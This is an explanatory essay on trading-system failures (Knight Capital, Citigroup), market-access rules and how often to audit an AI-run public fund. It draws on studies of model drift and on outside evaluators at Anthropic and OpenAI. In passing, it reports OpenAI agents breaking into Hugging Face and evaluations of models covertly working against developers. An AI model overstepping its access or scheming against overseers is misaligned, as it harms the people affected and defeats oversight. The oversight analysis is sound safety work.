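Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

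One of Knight's systems, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything activated the old function after that, it would keep sending smaller orders even after the large order had been filled.

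In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so the firm missed almost an hour and a half of warning.

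When trading began, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, and SMARS turned them into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts at the open, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly trace them. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

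Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The faulty manager of the $1 trillion fund in the earlier example took a whole trading day to lose that much.

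| When the orders stop | Loss at an even pace |
|---|---|
| Before the market opens | None |
| 1 minute after the open | $10 million |
| 5 minutes after | $51 million |
| 45 minutes after, as happened | $460 million |
| At the close, 6.5 hours after | $4 billion |

Assuming an even pace of losses is a simplification, since the total also depended on later share prices, but it shows how little a daily test of trades would have helped. Auditors running one after the close would have found the fault almost six hours after Knight had stopped it. If Knight had relied on that test to stop the orders, it would probably have gone bankrupt first, because even the actual loss left it with serious capital problems.

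A daily test of the software might have prevented the loss. If auditors had compared the code on the eight servers the night before, they would have found that one didn't match.

### Limits that act before the order

People set a hard limit in advance, so nobody has to make that decision during an emergency. Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

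Knight relied instead on a weak form of continuous monitoring, a screen that showed positions after the trades were made. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. It also ran late when trading was heavy.

The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). As the SEC applied it to Knight, the rule requires controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have implausible prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, states in its guidance page *Market Access Rule* that periodic tests of the controls form the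 basis for this certification.

The EU's technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), divides the work in a similar way but in more detail.

| When | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order | Blocks on orders above credit or capital limits, implausible orders and duplicates | Blocks on orders with extreme prices, values or sizes, and on excessive numbers of messages |
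| During trading | Supervisory procedures | Alerts within five seconds, and a function that can immediately cancel all unexecuted orders |
| Every year | Review of the controls and the chief executive's certification | Self-assessment, audited by internal auditors if the firm has them, and a stress test |

The standard requires a firm to stress-test its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. It also requires a counter that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on.

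The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, treats the standard as current law. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not itself binding, explains how national regulators should apply it. When software splits an order, ESMA expects the firm to catch loops by checking the running total of the pieces against the size of the original order. At Knight, such a check would have stopped each order once it was complete, even with Power Peg running.

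ESMA says that firms that use AI to decide what to trade should account for the full range of its possible signals when they set their limits. Many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Last year's limits may therefore be wrong for an automated manager that learns during operation, even if nobody has deliberately changed anything.

These rules apply to brokers and investment firms, so a public fund that trades through a broker will usually be subject to the broker's limits even if it has set none itself. This makes the fourth premise too strong. But the broker sets its limits to protect itself and the market, and has no reason to enforce a mandate that caps each of the fund's holdings at 5%. Limits on share orders also don't help if the manager decides to close a smelter.

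### Seven hundred warnings at Citigroup

A warning does not work as a hard limit if the trader can dismiss it. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024). The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

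Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to a program that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it received, before the trader cancelled the order, according to the FCA's announcement of its fine. The program's slow pace probably limited the sales more than Citigroup's monitoring did. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* quotes the FCA's finding that the monitoring was ineffective and too slow to pass on internal alerts.

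The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* points out that a hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole $444 billion, but that Citigroup didn't have one.

ESMA now draws this distinction explicitly. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block, and traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order. Firms may add softer warnings at lower thresholds, and ESMA recommends making traders dismiss them with a deliberate step, such as retyping the order.

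### Testing the limits once a year

Software can enforce a limit within a fraction of a second, but it can't determine whether the limit is set correctly. Judging that takes longer, and a yearly audit can do it well if the auditors ask the right question.

Knight's reviews were too narrow. When the rule took effect in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. According to the SEC, neither this assessment nor the later reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether Knight needed controls on old code. An auditor would make much the same mistake by checking only whether Michigan's fraud software followed its own rules.

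Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend exercise, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it should have stated that the firm's controls complied.

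The EU standard has an advantage because internal auditors check the self-assessment. Under the American rule as the SEC described it, Knight was largely reviewing itself. An auditor from outside the trading and technology departments would have been more likely, though not certain, to ask why the $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything.

The SEC published its order 441 days after the accident, and it could not recover the $460 million Knight had lost. The $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) was small by comparison, but the order also required Knight to pay for an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, capital limits and emergency procedures. If a firm survives its first accident, a late report can still lead it to add missing limits before the next one.

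Auditors of an automated manager could use a dummy portfolio to test each limit in the mandate, and compare the software's list of limits with the ways the fund could lose money. They could also check how often each limit blocks an order, a statistic that ESMA expects firms to collect. A limit that has never blocked an order may be sensible, far too loose or disconnected, and a test order can at least rule out disconnection.

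Even well-chosen limits allow large losses to build up slowly. Suppose the $1 trillion fund's manager may trade no more than $10 billion a day, and the software blocks any order priced more than 1% worse than the market. Bad prices can cost the fund at most $100 million a day. But the earlier fault, which wasted 0.1% of every trade, would stay under the 1% limit and still cost $2.5 billion a year. Tightening the limit to 0.1% would prevent some of this loss but would probably block many reasonable trades.

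The fourth premise is therefore false for large, sudden breaches if a fund has suitable hard limits, but close to true for slow losses within those limits. A delay of a few days or weeks matters least for these slow losses.

### What a stop costs

Stopping a manager that is working properly costs money too. If p is the chance that an alarm is genuine, L is the loss that a halt would prevent and C is the cost of halting a sound manager, a halt is worthwhile on average when

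p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a needless one-hour halt costs a fund $1 million in missed trades. A fault like Knight's would cost about $610 million in that hour, so halting would be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault were above about 0.2%. The fault that costs $10 million a trading day loses about $1.5 million an hour, so the chance would have to be above about 40%. An alarm that is right one time in fifty would justify a halt in the first case but not in the second.

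The number of alarms also matters. The statistical test in the earlier example flagged about 509 of 100,000 decisions a day. If every alarm triggered a halt, a manager trading around the clock would have stopped about every three minutes. A sudden jump in the size of the fund's positions is a better trigger for an automatic halt than a trade that looks unusual.

A halt also doesn't reverse completed trades. The EU's cancellation function applies only to orders that haven't been executed, and Knight still had to sell its unwanted shares after it stopped trading. Selling in a hurry is expensive. A fund that sold $5 billion of shares in one afternoon at an average of 3% below the market price would lose $150 million. Selling them over two weeks might cost only 0.3%, or $15 million, but prices could fall in the meantime. The European Commission's standard requires that firms can shut down their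 software without disrupting the market and have another way to manage the remaining positions.

Halts are most likely during a crisis, when prices swing and orders are large, which is also when they would do a fund the most harm. Suppose falling markets require the fund to post $2 billion in collateral by the end of the day. If the manager is frozen and nobody else knows how to sell the fund's bonds, the fund could default despite holding hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. To prevent this, it would need a small team that practises raising cash by hand.

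Whoever controls the switch also has a great deal of power, because stopping a manager means deciding that the fund should keep exactly what it holds at that moment. A minister who controlled it could prevent the fund from selling shares in a favoured company before an election and call the halt a precaution. If the firm that operates the manager earns fees from trading, it is tempted to keep the manager running, since every stop reduces its income and suggests that it made a mistake.

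Giving the national audit office the power to stop the manager would keep that power away from both of them. But if auditors could stop transactions, as China's audit law allows, they would have to review their own decision each time they did.

The EU rules offer partial answers. The person who monitors trading for the risk department must not report to the traders and must be able to challenge them. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough to do this, and an IT department lacks the necessary powers. (Knight left its response mostly to the technology team.) A firm that uses another company's software must also be able to suspend it without that company's consent. This would matter a great deal to a fund that bought its automated manager from an AI developer.

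A fund could let any one of several duty officers stop the manager but require two people from different departments to restart it. The software could send the auditors a record of each stop and the reason for it. Once a year, the auditors could check whether officers had stopped the manager for improper reasons and which serious alarms nobody had acted on.

### Stopping part of the manager

A complete halt is often unnecessary. ESMA describes narrower responses, such as cancelling one order or barring an algorithm from a single market or type of investment, as well as withdrawing from trading entirely. A fund could similarly reduce its manager's authority by size or asset class. The table shows these options for the $1 trillion fund whose manager wastes 0.1% of the $10 billion it trades each day.

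| Response | Daily loss from the fault | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Everything |
| Cut trading to $1 billion a day | $1 million | Make small changes and raise some cash |
| Ban an asset class that accounts for 30% of trading | None if the fault affects only that class, $7 million if it affects all classes equally | Trade everything else |
| Halt completely | None | Nothing |

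Cutting size works even if nobody knows what is wrong. Banning an asset class is less disruptive than cutting size if the fund has identified the fault, but may achieve little if it hasn't. The EU standard therefore requires firms to be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible. Knight could have stopped its losses by disconnecting one server, but its staff didn't know which one, and their attempt at a targeted fix spread the fault to the other seven.

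For slow faults, reducing trading size is usually the better first step, because the fund can keep meeting its obligations while people investigate. That isn't enough for a fault as fast as Knight's, since a 90% cut would still have left the firm losing about $1 million a minute. For fast faults, it is safer to halt everything, find the cause and then restart with narrow limits. The EU standard already requires firms to set limits on order sizes, positions and the number of markets before they put a new algorithm into use. A fund could do the same for a repaired algorithm, starting at $1 billion a day and raising the limit as the algorithm passes the tests.

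## Setting audit intervals by how fast things change

When a fund restarts a repaired algorithm with narrow limits and raises them as the algorithm passes tests, it times its checks by events rather than by the calendar. Researchers who write about auditing AI companies have begun to recommend something similar on a larger scale. They would review a board's supervision at long intervals, check software settings continuously, and start a new review after any big change.

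### What determines the interval

Suppose an audit costs C, faults start f times a year, and each fault costs L a year until an audit finds it. If auditors come every T years and never miss a fault, each one runs for T/2 on average. The audits and the faults together then cost C/T + f × L × T/2 a year, which is lowest when

T = √(2C ÷ (f × L))

Testing the $1 trillion fund's trades might cost $4,000 a run, mostly for the people who check the alarms. The fault that wastes 0.1% of every trade costs $2.5 billion a year. If such a fault starts once in five years, the best interval between tests is one trading day. A review of whether the board understands what it approves might cost $500,000. If the board stops understanding once in ten years, and each lapse costs the fund $10 million a year, the best interval between reviews is one year.

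The best audit frequency rises with the square root of the fault rate, so a rough estimate of that rate is good enough. If faults were ten times as frequent, auditors should come only about three times as often. Ignoring the timing of software updates is a bigger weakness of this rule than relying on rough estimates. Faults often arrive with an update, so a test the day after one is worth much more than a test the day before.

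*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident when they occur, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's settings.

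Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, the finding that a fund's trading limits match its mandate could name the versions of the limits and the mandate that the auditors compared. If someone changed either, software would mark the finding as lapsed. This is a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues say their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

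More frequent audits also burden the people they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) weighs this burden against the benefit of more current findings for three kinds of audit. Its ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the fund examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Level of audit | Example in a fund | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
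|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How the AI model values companies | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access rights, logs and trading limits | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may change the mandate or stop the manager | Slowly | Low | Low |

The model-level audit gives the most direct evidence about the model's behaviour, but it costs the most and has to be repeated the most often. The audit cost C should include disruption as well as the auditors' pay. A ten-day audit that delays an improvement worth $1 million a day costs $10 million on top of that pay. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different audit frequencies for different subjects.

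### Findings that outlive their subject

An audit report can accurately describe software that is no longer in use. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days. If a fund replaced its model that often, a report with Samruk-Kazyna's 160-day lag would always describe a model the fund had already replaced. In almost half of cases, the fund would have replaced the successor too. A fund can update less often, but only if its supplier keeps the old model available.

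Close access to the developer doesn't remove the delay. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had extensive confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. An early warning loses much of its value in that time, and Anthropic had already released newer models.

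### The same audit a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how long audit findings last. Facchini audited AI models that make investment decisions. Each model received a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. In each audit, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and origin, and the universities were either famous (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Every combination ran 25 times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per audit.

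Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and ran a second audit in September and October 2026, covering 248,400 decisions in all. By then, the providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available through the service he had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from famous universities, but the average gap had shrunk from about €17,000 to €13,000. An advantage for French names over white American names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects he measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed his strictest test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of decisions, as the sample. The evidence for an overall change is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular effect.

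The newer models favoured the same founders as the older ones, but in different ways. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from famous universities 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported a big improvement.

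Across all 16 audits of the original pitch, founders from famous universities received more money on average. When six models judged six different pitches, the preference also held in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. (He doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since a good degree might predict success.) If a fund switched suppliers, the preference would probably remain, but the old measurement of it would be useless.

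The study has weaknesses. The 2025 records don't show which model answered, and Facchini developed most of his theory after seeing both years' data. He also ran each 2026 model only twice on the original pitch, too few to establish how much its results normally vary. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 almost doubled in five weeks while the model's name stayed the same, and he can't say whether the model had changed or its results just vary that much. Either would be a problem for someone relying on a yearly audit.

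### Announced and unannounced changes

Facchini argues that a change to the model should trigger a new audit, and wants providers to identify the exact version behind every answer. The providers' documents support him, because none of the notice periods he found reached a year. OpenAI and Mistral both state a notice period of six months for generally available models, but gave only three months' notice for the two models he checked. Google stated no minimum for stable versions. From 8 October 2026, it redirected requests for one model to a newer one under the old name, and disclosed this in a changelog rather than in the model's answers. No contract he examined guaranteed a stable model.

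But if only announced changes triggered an audit, auditors would have missed his own main finding, because nobody announced a change to GPT-4.1 between the two Septembers. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Auditors therefore also need regular tests to find unannounced changes.

Auditors could give the model the same invented investment proposals every day and compare its answers with earlier ones. With 5,400 answers before a change and 5,400 after it, Facchini could usually have detected a shift as large as the one in GPT-4.1's preference for famous universities. A fund that asked 540 questions a day would need about ten days to collect 5,400 answers. It could also ask all 5,400 questions in one day, because a model's answers, unlike investment results, are available whenever auditors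 want them. But auditors would learn little about other names from more answers about the same 36.

The fund could avoid much of the problem by running a model on its own computers, because it would then decide when to change the model. This is possible if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Yearly audits and lifetime monitoring in law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits of large AI developers every year from 2028. The auditors will examine the developer, so a fund that uses the developer's model will still need its own audit of how the model invests.

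New York City has had a narrower yearly rule since July 2023. Employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit, and they can rely on the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini's results suggest that a year is too long if the tool depends on a model that someone else can change.

The EU AI Act requires the company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. This removes the gap between yearly audits, but it is continuous monitoring rather than continuous auditing because the company is checking its own product. If the system is built on another company's model, that other company controls changes to the model, and Facchini understands the Act to set no notice period for those changes. The Act doesn't list venture screening as high-risk, so these duties may not apply to a fund's automated manager.

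### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

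Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

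In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. As a result, readers can't properly check METR's conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes all four projects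 but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI's evaluators also have less access than an employee has. They can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

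| Arrangement | How often | Who checks | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditors | State law |
| New York City's hiring rule | Result serves for up to a year | Independent auditor hired by the employer | City law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Throughout the system's lifetime | The company that offers the system | EU law |
| Anthropic and METR | Case by case | Six METR employees | Agreement between them |
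| OpenAI and its four assessors | Separate projects, some with fixed lengths | METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire | Agreements between OpenAI and each assessor |

The laws require regular checks but don't tie them to changes in the model. Companies can arrange a check whenever a model changes, but they also influence its scope and what the public learns. In an earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR had ten business days to test the model before its release, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

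### A schedule for a national fund

A government that creates an automated fund can require both regular checks and checks after changes, because it writes the fund's law and is the software supplier's customer. One possible schedule has six layers:

| Layer | When | Question | Owner | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Every order | Is this order allowed? | The fund's risk department | Duty officers, with a copy for internal auditors |
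| Embedded tests | Daily | Did the trades follow the mandate, and do outside records match? | Internal auditors | The board's audit committee, with serious alarms copied to the national audit office |
| Re-examination | At each change of model or mandate | Do earlier findings still hold? | Internal auditors with outside specialists | The board, before the new version gets full authority |
| Random deep inspection | About twice a year, unannounced | What do the routine tests miss? | National audit office | The board, then parliament |
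| Yearly opinion | After the books close | Are the accounts right, and did the controls work all year? | National audit office | Parliament and the public |
| Performance review | Every five years | Did the fund use public money well? | National audit office | Parliament and the public |

Suppose the supplier redirects the fund's requests to a newer model one day. The new model's orders stay within the hard limits, so the software lets them through. That night the daily test detects an unfamiliar version number, and the fund cuts trading from $10 billion a day to $1 billion. The auditors give the new model their standard proposals and compare its answers with the old model's stored ones. They find that the new model values unlisted mining companies about 15% higher. The board then has to decide whether the higher valuations are an improvement, and until it decides, the manager may not buy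 such companies.

If the supplier doesn't reveal version numbers, the fund depends on the slower comparison of answers, so the new model could trade at full size for about ten days.

The fund also has to define which changes require a full re-examination. A new model or a new mandate always should, but correcting a typo in a report shouldn't. Because an operator could split one big change into twenty small ones to stay below the threshold, the auditors should also re-examine the manager once small changes have accumulated for, say, three months. Urgent repairs need an exception, since waiting two weeks for the auditors to examine a fix for a serious fault would prolong the damage. The fund should install the fix at once under reduced trading limits and have it examined afterwards.

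Five years of returns are too few to judge investment skill, so reviewers should compare recorded forecasts with what happened at the fund's factories and mines, and judge how well people chose each new version of the automated manager. They could also pool evidence across reviews, so that the third would draw on 15 years of results.

### What the schedule costs

The hard limits are part of the ordinary cost of running the fund. The rest might need this much work:

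| Layer | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded tests | Four people full-time | 880 |
| Re-examinations | Four a year, five people for ten days each | 200 |
| Random inspections | Two a year, six people for 20 days each | 240 |
| Yearly opinion | One a year | 400 |
| Performance review | 600 days every five years | 120 |
| Total | | 1,840 |

This amounts to a little over eight full-time jobs, which cost about $2.1 million a year at $250,000 each. The fault that wastes 0.1% of every trade costs the $1 trillion fund $10 million a day. Even if the true cost of the schedule were ten times higher, it would pay for itself by ending such a fault about two trading days sooner.

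The schedule is harder to justify for a small fund. At a $10 billion fund with the same trading pattern, the fault would cost $100,000 a day, so the schedule would have to end it 21 trading days sooner to justify its cost. A small fund could reasonably run fewer random inspections or share its auditors with other public bodies.

### Too few people who can do the work

The re-examinations and random inspections need people who understand AI models. Together they take 440 days of work a year, the equivalent of two full-time specialists, but an inspection needs six people at once, and such people are hard to find. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the existing evaluators as a handful of small groups and raises the question of who will pay for them.

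After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their view had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly expects METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

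A fund can save specialists for the work that needs them. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary IT auditors can do much of the system-level work, such as checking access rights and logs. Several national audit offices could also share a team of specialists, which would keep the team busy between inspections and make it less dependent on one government. The offices would need separate people for the re-examinations and the random inspections, because specialists should not inspect a model they approved.

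### Access before the contract

The specialists also need data that the supplier may not want to give them. Even at Anthropic, METR's staff can't see the models' architecture. The fund should ask for this data before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants its business. The contract should require a version number with every answer and enough notice of each change to test the old and new models side by side. Three months' notice is plenty for a ten-day re-examination. Facchini found that Together AI, the company through which he used DeepSeek's models, promises only three days' notice before redirecting requests to another model.

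The auditors also need to talk to the supplier's staff without asking the supplier's permission each time. Even then, employees may not speak openly if they fear being punished for it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. The fund's contract could forbid the supplier to punish anyone for answering an auditor's questions.

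A small country may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. It could instead use a model with published weights, which might be less capable but which the auditors could test as they like.

Confidentiality also affects what parliament can learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to boards and sometimes regulators. A national audit office could likewise publish a summary and give the full report to a closed parliamentary committee, but the office rather than the supplier should decide what to remove.

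### Green lights

If the schedule works, the board will see all green indicators every morning, and after a few hundred mornings the directors may stop asking what the indicators measure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings.

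An indicator can also be green only because of how the problem was defined. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer answered that its scores met a different definition of fairness. An indicator based on the developer's definition would have been green despite the disparity the journalists found.

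Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to estimate the risk that a system breaks a rule, rather than just report a pass or a fail. Suppose auditors check 60 random decisions and find no breach. The true breach rate could still be almost 5%, which would be about 25,000 breaches a year for a manager that makes one decision a minute. Reporting a breach rate "below 5%" is therefore much more accurate than reporting a pass.

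The auditors can also plant a fault every month without telling the people who watch the screen, for example by giving the dummy portfolio a wrong price. If nobody reacts, either the test is broken or the people watching have stopped doing their job. Even if those people catch all 12 faults in a year, their true detection rate could be as low as 78%, and real faults may be harder to notice than planted ones.

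These precautions test the indicators the fund already has. To find problems that nobody thought to measure, the auditors who prepare the yearly opinion should choose a few dozen of the manager's decisions, read the complete files and write down what they think of each one before looking at its indicators. If they think a purchase was foolish but every indicator is green, they should find out why no test caught it.
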